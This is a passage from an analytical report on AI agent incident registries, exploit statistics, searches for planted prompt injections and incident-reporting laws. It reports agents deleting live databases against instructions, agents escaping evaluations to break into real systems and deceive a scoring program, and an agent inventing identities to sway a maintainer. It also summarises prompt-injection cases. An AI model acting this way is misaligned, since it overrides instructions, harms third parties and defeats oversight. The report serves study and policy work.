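Detailed accounts of cases such as the evaluation break-ins show how AI agents can cause harm, but not how often they do. Several organisations now publish lists of AI incidents, some of which mix laboratory attacks with thefts and deleted databases. The Agent Incident Registry, which labels EchoLeak as demonstrated, is meant to keep laboratory attacks separate from real harm. Its public site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), says that "the counts mean nothing" once a list mixes the two.

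### How 602 candidates became 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, CVE records, company reports, court documents and news articles, and found 602 candidate records. They compared identifiers, quotations, dates and titles to find possible duplicates, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

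Each record needs at least one source that the team has retrieved, with a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or the flaw. The team excluded another 52 leads from every statistic because they failed this test. The rule keeps out rumours, but a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim. For 30 of the records, that claim comes from secondary reporting.

The registry covers AI systems that act, for example by using tools, writing code or driving a vehicle. It excludes deepfakes and most jailbreaks that only produce text. Each record covers one event, campaign or flaw of any size, so an attack on thousands of people counts the same as a test on one laptop.

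As well as noting whether an event caused harm, Kumar and colleagues give each record one of four disclosure routes:

- In the wild: somebody observed a real attack or attempted attack.
- Safety failure: the system failed without an attacker. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.
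- Responsible disclosure: somebody reported a vulnerability in a shipped product.
- Research demonstration: researchers showed what an attack could do.

A successful test on a live product does not count as realised harm unless it affects somebody outside the test.

| Disclosure route | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
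| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

### Why 38 per cent is not a risk estimate

The 38 per cent in the last row depends heavily on how many researchers' findings the registry contains, so it doesn't measure the chance that an incident involving an AI agent will cause harm. The 202 in-the-wild and safety-failure records include 179 cases of harm, while the 285 disclosures and demonstrations include only five.

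Suppose researchers had published half as many findings and the same proportion had caused harm. The registry would then contain 142.5 of these records and 2.5 cases of harm, if we allow fractions. The overall share would be

(179 + 2.5) / (202 + 142.5) = 181.5 / 344.5,

or about 53 per cent. Attackers would have done no more damage and agents would have made no more mistakes. In general, if k is the number of disclosures and demonstrations as a multiple of the present number,

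share = (179 + 5k) / (202 + 285k).

| Research and disclosure records | Overall share with realised harm |
|---|---|
| Twice as many (k = 2) | 24% |
| Present number (k = 1) | 38% |
| Half as many (k = 0.5) | 53% |
| None (k = 0) | 89% |

An estimate of risk would need a different denominator, such as the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they had performed, and the registry has neither. Agents that work properly don't produce records, and most harmless mistakes don't either. The lack of records for harmless mistakes probably also explains why 95 per cent of the recorded safety failures caused harm. An agent that deletes a company's live database is more likely to make the news than one that deletes a temporary file.

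The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems but only 8 per cent of those about assistants. This difference does not by itself show that autonomy is dangerous, because 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems came from real attacks or safety failures, compared with 7 of the 83 about assistants. When the researchers gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure routes, the share of records with realised harm was 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems and 42 per cent for assistants.

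That adjustment does not show that autonomy is safe either. Some of the groups contain only one or two real attacks or failures, so a single record can change the result a lot. More autonomous agents may well cause more harm, but the registry's data can't show whether they do.

The number of near misses in the table also depends on how the term is defined. If it includes attacks that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has used, all 303 records without realised harm could qualify. Under a narrower definition, the only candidates are the 18 in-the-wild attacks and five safety failures that caused no known harm. Some of those 23 may not qualify either, because not every failed attack put somebody in danger.

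### Five research records with real consequences

Kumar and colleagues list five disclosures and demonstrations that did affect real people or companies. They identify each one only by number, but the details of four match published research, and the other is very probably the unauthorised Cline release.

The clearest of the four is AIR-2026-0018. Early in 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published an add-on for Clawdbot, the AI assistant later renamed OpenClaw. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he inflated its download count by 4,000 to make it look trustworthy. People who used it saw a message saying he had harmlessly hacked them. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot* reports that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

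The registry counts 16 people whose machines ran O'Reilly's code without their consent. He could have demonstrated most of the attack on his own machines, although that would not have shown whether strangers would trust the inflated number. Because he ran the code on strangers' machines, the experiment was not a live demonstration, and the "realised" label is correct even though the harm was slight.

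AIR-2025-0010 concerns code that Microsoft's Copilot could still retrieve after its owners had deleted it or made it private. Microsoft's Bing search engine had kept copies. Lasso Security's *Lasso uncovers sensitive private GitHub repositories exposed in Microsoft Copilot* reports more than 300 exposed keys, tokens and other secrets, some of which gave access to company systems. The AI Incident Database reproduces findings that cover 20,580 code repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations.

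Lasso told Microsoft in November 2024, and Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's copies in January 2025. This was a real loss of privacy, because at least one group of strangers read the material. Code from 16,290 organisations was available, but there is no count of how many had code or passwords stolen.

The label for AIR-2025-0012 is harder to justify. Truffle Security searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers often use as training data. Its *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data* reports 11,908 secrets that still worked. The registry treats this as realised harm because the credentials were valid and the affected vendors replaced or cancelled them.

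But these secrets were already on public web pages, where anyone could have found them without AI. Cancelling them was a sensible precaution that may have prevented harm. Enkrypt AI counts a record as realised only if somebody suffered consequences "because of an AI agent", and no agent seems to have caused this exposure.

AIR-2024-0014 involved "huggingface-cli", a Python package that appeared in AI models' recommendations but did not exist. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed this and published an empty package under that name, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also published a dummy package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba included "huggingface-cli" in its installation instructions for one project.

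Lanyado's experiment shows that people act on false advice from AI models, but installing an empty package does very little harm. The AI Incident Database calls it "an example of harm" regardless of "the framing of it as an experiment", and cites the potential for malware. A malicious package could have done serious harm, so the experiment is a good demonstration of a danger and belongs in the category the Agent Incident Registry created for such cases.

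If Kumar and colleagues relabelled the Truffle Security and Lanyado records, the overall share of records with realised harm would fall from 38 to 37 per cent. The disagreement matters more to someone who uses these records as examples of harm than to someone who reads only the totals.

### Limits of the registry

Sources that publish more contribute more records. One independent research site, Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Without that site, the share of records in this group with realised harm would rise from 24 to 31 per cent. Without the ten largest sources, it would be 40 per cent.

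Coverage is also uneven by language and country, because the team searched in English and relied on English summaries for some events in non-English-speaking countries. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether a safeguard worked, which makes it hard to judge defences.

One curator made or approved the original labels. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels. This kind of review can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement. They also mark 113 records where it is debatable whether the agent acted, was the target, or only advised a person.

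The registry team's employer sells security products for agents, so it may benefit if customers think agents are dangerous. Labelling most of the records as harmless demonstrations works against that interest, but the team's choices about which events to include could still favour the employer. The team plans a corrections process independent of the employer, but this was not yet running when the team froze the data.

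Enkrypt AI suggests that researchers could use the registry to "measure trends", but Kumar and colleagues caution in their paper that changes over time reflect which events became public, not changes in deployment risk. That caution is justified, since a busy year for security researchers would lower the share of harmful events even if attackers were also busier.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a test of whether planted instructions can misdirect an AI agent. All 1,054 of InjecAgent's cases involve an attacker. An agent that passed every one could still delete a database by mistake, as the Replit agent reportedly did. Test designers can use the registry's 92 safety failures as examples, but not to estimate how common such failures are.

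### Flaws found by AI and flaws in AI

The security company VulnCheck counts attacks on software vulnerabilities of all kinds. It keeps its own catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which accepts flaws that CISA has not listed in its catalogue. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, used this catalogue to examine 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent.

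Most of these are flaws found by AI, not flaws in AI products, so they provide almost no evidence about how often attackers succeed against chatbots or agents. The exploited ones include flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing program Ghost.

Garrity notes that 1.3 per cent is close to the general rate of 1.4 per cent for the first half of 2026, and concludes that AI-found flaws do not appear more likely to attract attackers. This is plausible, but the two rates measure different things. The 1.3 per cent is the proportion of flaws in a particular group that attackers have used. VulnCheck calculated the general rate by dividing the 495 flaws it added to its catalogue in six months by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Many of the 495 were much older. If most of the AI-found flaws are recent, attackers have had little time to use them, and the eventual rate could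 be higher.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how long after publication the first evidence of exploitation appeared for those 495 flaws:

| Time after the CVE's publication | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may be getting faster, but the median can also fall because fewer old flaws enter the catalogue, even if attackers take just as long to exploit new ones. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent, and the number exploited within a month stayed at around 200, although companies and researchers published far more CVEs.

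The attack on LMDeploy came about 12 hours after the flaw's main public listing. According to these figures, such speed is common among flaws that attackers use, but attackers use only a small minority of flaws. VulnCheck's ratio of 1.4 per cent implies that about 35,000 CVEs appeared in those six months, so the 116 flaws in the first row would equal about 0.3 per cent of them.

*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) omits this distinction when it reports that "half of all flaws" are now first exploited within 80 days. The 80-day median covers only the 495 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, while half of all CVEs from the period would be more than 17,000 flaws.

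Garrity also criticises publicity for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with AI. Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to the programme, and attackers are known to have exploited one of them. He is right to criticise Anthropic for having stopped updating its public list of findings, but the single exploited flaw is weaker evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Most of the findings have no CVE, so VulnCheck could not match them to attacks. The programme was also meant to get flaws fixed before criminals learned of them, so few attacks could mean that it worked.

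VulnCheck separately reports a more relevant figure of 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products, including Ray, Ollama (which runs models) and Langflow (which people use to build AI applications). It saw attackers use 10 of the 28 against its decoys, which are real vulnerable machines that it monitors. After breaking into Langflow, attackers looked for login details and installed cryptocurrency miners. CISA had listed neither of the two Langflow flaws they used.

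These are real attacks, though the ones on decoys had no customer victims. They mainly target the software around AI models, as the ShadowRay campaigns did. VulnCheck does not give the total number of published flaws in AI products, so 28 can't be turned into a rate. The count would also leave out prompt injections without a CVE.

### Searching for attacks on deployed AI

Google looked for attacks more directly by searching Common Crawl for text that website owners had planted to influence AI systems. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers first searched for known wording, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. They sorted the results into pranks, helpful guidance, attempts to improve search rankings, attempts to keep AI agents away, and malicious attacks.

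This sorting matters because only some planted instructions are meant to hurt anyone. A website might contain instructions for visiting AI systems to speak like a pirate, recommend its products or send it private data. All three are prompt injections, but they would belong in different categories. The reviewers have to infer each instruction's purpose from the text, so they could mistake a researcher's test page for an attack, or the reverse.

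Google found mostly individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Its researchers thought one potentially devastating instruction was probably too simple to work. Malicious examples increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure does not show how many there were. The search did not cover the main social media sites and, because it looked for known wording, could have missed new methods.

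Google's search found instructions that people had planted, but it did not show whether any assistant had read or obeyed them. AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) nevertheless reports that public web pages are "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents. To support that claim, Google would have needed records from the agents showing, for example, that one sent a message or deleted a file after reading a planted instruction.

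The security company Forcepoint also searched for planted instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools. That inference is reasonable, though shared templates could also come from marketing plugins like those Microsoft found in its study of memory poisoning.

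Honeypots provide better evidence of what attackers do after they reach a system. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI services hosted by several cloud providers in several parts of the world. Comparing visits across these locations helps the researchers distinguish a scan of the whole internet from an attack on a particular kind of target. They also look at what visitors do, because a visitor that only checks whether a server exists may be a researcher or a search engine, while one that tries to run its own programs there is much more likely to be an attacker.

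Zenity Labs reports attacks within a day of a CVE's publication. Some visitors to its decoys tried to use the decoys' AI models at the owner's expense, and one pointed an automated hacking agent at a live website. The company argues that AI security research is still too confined to laboratories, and its results support the need for more field data. However, it sells AI security products and its report gives no total number of attacks, so readers can't tell whether these examples are typical.

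Web searches and honeypots also miss different attacks. A honeypot attracts people looking for exposed servers, while a web search finds instructions on public pages. Neither would detect an attack like EchoLeak, which would arrive in a company's private email.

### Severity scores on a mixed list

In its launch announcement, PointGuard AI (2026) said that its tracker documents "real-world" AI security incidents. But the list also includes vulnerabilities with no reported victims and attacks that researchers carried out in laboratories. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* (2026) gives every entry a severity score out of 10, and some demonstrations score higher than real intrusions:

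| Entry | What the tracker reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor sandbox flaws | Attackers could take over a developer's machine | 8.2 |
| PocketOS | A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups | 8.0 |
| AutoJack | Microsoft researchers demonstrated an attack on browsing agents | 7.8 |
| Meta's account recovery chatbot | Attackers took over up to 20,225 Instagram accounts | 7.7 |
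| Six AI browsers | Researchers extracted login details in controlled tests | 7.5 |
| Fake tool for OpenAI's Codex | A malicious package stole developers' login tokens for a month | 7.2 |
| Gemini evaluation | A Google model entered three real companies' systems during a test | 6.1 |

PointGuard ranks some harmful attacks above research demonstrations. It gives 9.1 to a data theft from the cloud company Vercel and 8.5 to the break-in at Hugging Face, but 5.2 to a laboratory attack on agents' memories. Its scores can also differ from CVSS scores, since it gives 6.0 to a Microsoft flaw with a CVSS score of 10.

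The higher scores may be justified. If attackers used AutoJack widely, the damage could exceed the theft of 20,225 Instagram accounts, and a company choosing what to fix needs to know that. But the company can't tell from the same score whether an attack has happened. Someone who sorted the list by severity to find the worst incidents would see AutoJack ranked above the Instagram theft.

PointGuard could prevent this by adding a column for realised harm, as the Agent Incident Registry does. PointGuard often has the information already. For example, it writes that Microsoft disclosed AutoJack "as research rather than an active attack".

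## Reporting laws and proposals: which events must be disclosed

The Agent Incident Registry and similar lists can include only events that somebody chose to publish. Several laws now require companies to report certain events, usually in confidence to a public authority. These laws do not normally require anyone to report a security researcher's good-faith demonstration.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | First deadline | Applies from |
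|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | A national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 August 2026, with little effect yet |
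| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | A state office | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

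The Cyber Resilience Act deadline comes from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, and Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines for Article 73 and SB 53. New York's governor announced the 72-hour limit, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

### Active exploitation under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers connected hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a flaw is an "actively exploited vulnerability" if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission.

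This is close to CISA's test for its KEV catalogue, but CISA also counts failed attempts and attacks on decoys. Recital 68 of the CRA, which guides interpretation of the law but is not binding, describes active exploitation as a malicious actor causing a security breach that affects users or other people. On this reading, the attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy could count as exploitation for KEV without being reportable in the EU.

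A manufacturer cannot avoid the duty to report just by denying that a flaw is a vulnerability. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, whatever the vendor's opinion. Anyscale's position on Ray alone would therefore not have excused it from reporting the ShadowRay attacks. Timing gives it a better excuse, because manufacturers need not report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They must report exploitation they learn of after that date, even if the flaw itself is old.

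The second trigger is a "severe incident", which doesn't require a flaw in the product. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems. Recital 68 gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates.

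The first report can be brief. A fuller one is due within 72 hours, describing the general nature of the problem and any steps users can take. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour report for a severe incident. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* lists the maximum penalty as €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

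Manufacturers must also warn affected users, but they do not have to tell the public. If the manufacturer agrees, ENISA adds fixed vulnerabilities to a European database. ENISA will also publish a report on trends every two years. The CRA should therefore give authorities a much better count of attacks than outside researchers can get.

### Hosted AI services and free software

Many AI products are services that run on the vendor's computers, and the CRA may not cover them. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on this in July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the guidance by the law firm Orrick, the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run themselves, but generally not software they only reach over the internet. It does cover remote processing that the manufacturer provides and that an installed product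 needs for one of its functions.

The Copilot button in an installed copy of Word needs Microsoft's servers to work, so those servers probably count as part of the product. A similar assistant used only through a web browser may be a service that the Act doesn't cover. If criminals attacked both through the same flaw, the vendor might have to report only the attack on the installed product.

Free open-source software is usually outside the Act too, unless the supplier uses it to make money from other products or services. Selling optional support or training does not by itself bring the software under the Act.

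### Good-faith research and voluntary reports

Under Recital 68, vulnerabilities that people find through good-faith testing "should not be subject to mandatory notification". The exclusion is sensible because a duty to report every finding within a day would fill a central database with attack methods that nobody had yet used or fixed. If an attacker later uses the same flaw, the manufacturer's duty to report begins.

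Article 15 of the CRA lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability, threat, incident or near miss. The CRA uses the NIS2 definition of a near miss. People who report voluntarily take on no extra legal obligations by doing so, but they can still be criminally investigated.

ENISA's reporting platform opened in September 2026 for mandatory reports only, and ENISA says voluntary reporting will follow in a later phase. Article 15 also appears to apply only from December 2027, because recital 126 sets an earlier start date for mandatory reports but not for voluntary ones.

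Once it applies, Article 15 could help researchers whose reports a vendor ignores. If an outsider reports active exploitation or a severe incident, the response team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. Adnan Khan spent more than five weeks trying to get an answer from Cline. Had the article applied then, he could have reported to the response team once he saw signs of tampering. A report of a flaw that has not been exploited, like the one he sent on 1 January, would not create the same duty.

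### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act's trigger is harm, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Under its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
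- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The events that must be reported resemble the OECD's four kinds of harm, but most have a higher threshold, and near misses never qualify. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report any other qualifying event.

Article 73 requires reports from providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk requirements. These now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter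 of the Act as those requirements and may have been postponed with them, so it is doubtful whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills part of this gap. Companies sign it voluntarily, but it sets out how to meet a binding duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Pustozerova and colleagues call the Code's Commitment 9 the EU's most operationally detailed instrument on incident reporting. Its deadlines follow the same pattern as those in Article 73, with an additional five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

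### Deception under California and New York law

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
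- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. It excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exclusion, a company that tested whether its model would lie might have to report every test in which it did, and would have a reason to test less.

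If a tester gives a model a motive to hide its actions to see whether it will, any deception in that test is exempt from disclosure. The exemption does not apply if the same model hides its actions from the company during ordinary programming work.

A hacking test is a harder case because testers design it to elicit break-ins, not deception of the developer. A company could argue that a model told to attack will try to get round controls, so the exemption should cover whatever it does. The exemption seems better read as covering only tests designed to elicit deception, because "this behavior" refers to the deception in the same clause. The broader reading would also exempt many real escapes just because they began in a test.

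The clause covers only deception aimed at the model's developer. In AISI's tests, an agent invented identities to get an open-source maintainer to accept code. That conduct alone would not qualify, because the maintainer was not the model's developer.

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of safety incidents. Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version tied them to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

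### Four events under five definitions

The table applies each definition to four events, whether or not the rule was in force at the time. "Doubtful" means the facts or the law are open to dispute.

| Definition | EchoLeak | Amazon Q | Cline | OpenAI–Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA: actively exploited vulnerability | No | Doubtful, probably no: the weakness was in the build system | Doubtful, probably no: the weakness was in the release process | Doubtful: an AI agent may not be a "malicious actor" |
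| CRA: severe incident | No | Doubtful, probably yes: the extension is free | Doubtful, probably yes: the program is free | Doubtful, probably no: the main systems were hosted services |
| AI Act: serious incident | No | No | No | Doubtful: copying private data may have infringed fundamental rights |
| Code of Practice | No | No | Doubtful, probably no: the breach may not be serious enough | Doubtful, probably yes: an internal model did most of the damage |
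| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No | Doubtful: the deception clause may apply |

EchoLeak is the easiest case because there is no evidence that an attacker used the flaw or that anyone suffered harm. If Microsoft had found evidence in its logs that someone stole a merger plan, all five answers would have been different, or at least less certain.

The answers in the first two rows differ for Amazon Q and Cline because the intruders got in through the companies' own development systems. Orrick reports that the Commission does not treat such systems as part of the product. But what they did with that access fits the second trigger very well. AWS shipped malicious code to its customers. The code could not run, but under Article 14 the "introduction" of such code is enough. The main doubt is whether a free extension with public source code is a commercial product. It probably is if AWS uses it to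 sell its paid services.

The same question arises for Cline, along with the argument over whether the unwanted OpenClaw installation was malicious. But an incident can count as severe even if it is only "capable of leading" to malicious code. By 10 February, Khan had told Cline that somebody claimed to hold working release tokens, so Cline might have had to report a severe incident a week before the unauthorised version appeared.

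It is also unclear whether the Code requires disclosure of the Cline breach. Cline's vulnerable agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, so if an intruder tricked the agent into helping steal a token, the breach involved a general-purpose model. Anthropic would then have to decide whether the breach was serious, although the company might know little about what had happened at Cline.

It is unclear whether any law or proposal in the table requires disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, because the legislators mostly had other events in mind. Without permission, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in a package service to reach the internet. If that service ran on commercial software, the software's maker might have to report an exploited vulnerability, but only if an agent in a company's own test counts as a malicious actor. The AI Act does not require malicious intent, but a hacking test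 is unlikely to count as a high-risk use under Article 73.

The breach caused no known injury and nothing like $1 billion in damage, so only SB 53's deception clause could apply. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents aimed to fool a scoring program, which they expected to check how they had obtained their answers. That looks like an attempt to deceive the developer and defeat one of its controls. But breaking through a network barrier is not necessarily deception, and OpenAI could dispute that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

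OpenAI announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face a day after discovering it, well within California's 15-day reporting deadline. The state's definition of a reportable incident matters more for the earlier escapes, some of which an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May. If those escapes met the definition's deception clause, the deadline for reporting them would have passed in June, before the attack began.

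Events with a "no" in the table may still have had to be reported under other rules. According to Mondaq, the CRA does not replace other duties, such as those in the EU's data protection law, which could apply wherever somebody copied personal data.

### Voluntary reports of flaws and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes "issues" from incidents. An issue is a condition that could lead to harm, such as an unsafe design. An incident is an event that either causes harm or is a near miss. By these definitions, EchoLeak was an issue, and the Amazon Q incident was a near miss for its customers.

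Two voluntary proposals fall on opposite sides of that distinction. FLARE-AI, which includes an audit of 12 reporting systems, proposes a common report for flaws in AI systems, which would cover EchoLeak. The SAFE draft of August 2026 proposes confidential sharing of near misses, which would include the Amazon Q compromise.

A common flaw report could save researchers a lot of work when the same prompt injection affects several companies' products. It might also improve the information that vendors get, since Wei and Heim found that existing forms do not always record what harm or incident occurred. But it would not have helped at Cline, where nobody acted on the details Khan had already supplied. Researchers also cannot send a form to the many AI companies that have no reporting channel.

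Confidential sharing has a longer record in other industries. Wei and Heim compared US reporting systems in nine of these industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked at who reports to whom, what kinds of event are reported, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens afterwards.

One argument for the value of near misses is that there are so many of them. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. A hospital that investigated only the major cases would have far fewer chances to notice a dangerous routine. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, though no one knows whether the ratio is similar for AI.

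### Why pilots report and railways mostly do not

Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Besides confidentiality, companies evidently need to see some benefit from taking part.

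Wei and Heim suspect that incident reporting in AI could develop as it did in rail. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their staff have almost no unions like those that help run some aviation reporting programmes. But a few companies develop most of the leading models, and many of these companies use the same outside testers. The name collisions in Irregular's exercises affected more than one client, so an early confidential warning from one company could have helped another directly.

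Wei and Heim also find that few reporting systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible. People who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer their mistakes. The usual solution is to run two systems, one that sends compulsory reports of serious harm to a regulator and one that sends voluntary reports of near misses to a different body. The CRA only partly separates the two. Both kinds of report go to the same response teams and ENISA, and those teams must pass information from the compulsory reports to the authorities that enforce the Act.

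Compulsory reporting can work, but companies look for gaps in the definitions. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state data breach laws, which found that compulsory reporting to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 per cent in states that closed this gap. SB 53's exemption for evaluations could create a similar gap if companies read it to cover everything that happens during a test.

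Although cybersecurity is among the nine industries, Wei and Heim focus on harm that AI systems cause, not on attacks against those systems, so their lessons apply more easily to an agent that deletes a database than to a prompt injection. A report about an unfixed flaw may help attackers as well as defenders, whereas a pilot's report about a confusing runway sign helps other pilots without that risk.

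### Overload, legal exposure and help to attackers

A duty to report every AI near miss would produce far too many reports. Anthropic's wider search after its evaluation break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. If one in 100,000 contained a near miss (a rate invented for illustration), that search alone would have produced about 4,800 reports. Under the CRA, response teams may deal with mandatory reports first, so a large number of voluntary ones could go unread.

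A better threshold would depend on what prevented the harm. If a filter blocks a malicious email, a monthly count is probably enough. A full report makes sense when the planned defences failed and something else prevented the damage, such as the syntax error in the Amazon Q code or the maintainer who refused the AISI agent's contribution. These cases are fewer, and they reveal a weakness the company had not planned for.

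Even with a good threshold, companies' monitoring will miss some events. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. A near-miss system should therefore accept reports from customers and staff as well as from companies.

Legal exposure is a harder problem. A company that reports a near miss creates a record that it knew of a danger, and a later victim's lawyer will want to see it. Wei and Heim find broad agreement in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. But that protection should cover only the report, not the conduct it describes. If OpenAI had confidentially reported its agents' escapes in May, it should not have been able to use the report to defend letting the tests continue.

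The protection is also weakest where it might be most useful, because Article 15 of the CRA does not limit criminal investigations, and an evaluation that reaches somebody else's computer may involve a crime even if nobody intended one. Security researchers have the same problem, since in recital 75 the EU's legislators only encourage member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them and to exempt them from civil liability.

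Reports can help attackers if they leak or if too many people can read them. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned about attacks on the reporting infrastructure. A database of exploited, unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for spies. The CRA reduces the risk by limiting what the 72-hour report requires to the general nature of an exploit. It also lets a response team delay sharing the report with other countries, for example while a fix is pending.

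A useful report on most near misses doesn't need to include the attack itself. Other companies could learn from Cline that an agent reading public messages should not share temporary files with a release system, without seeing the text that tricked the agent. Investigators may need the full logs, but they can ask the company for them and keep them out of the shared report.

Near-miss reporting is most justified for real events in which an AI agent or a planned defence failed, so a confidential system could start with those. If only researchers have used a flaw, coordinated disclosure already gets the details to the vendor, who can fix it. Also requiring a report would add little and would create another copy of the attack details.
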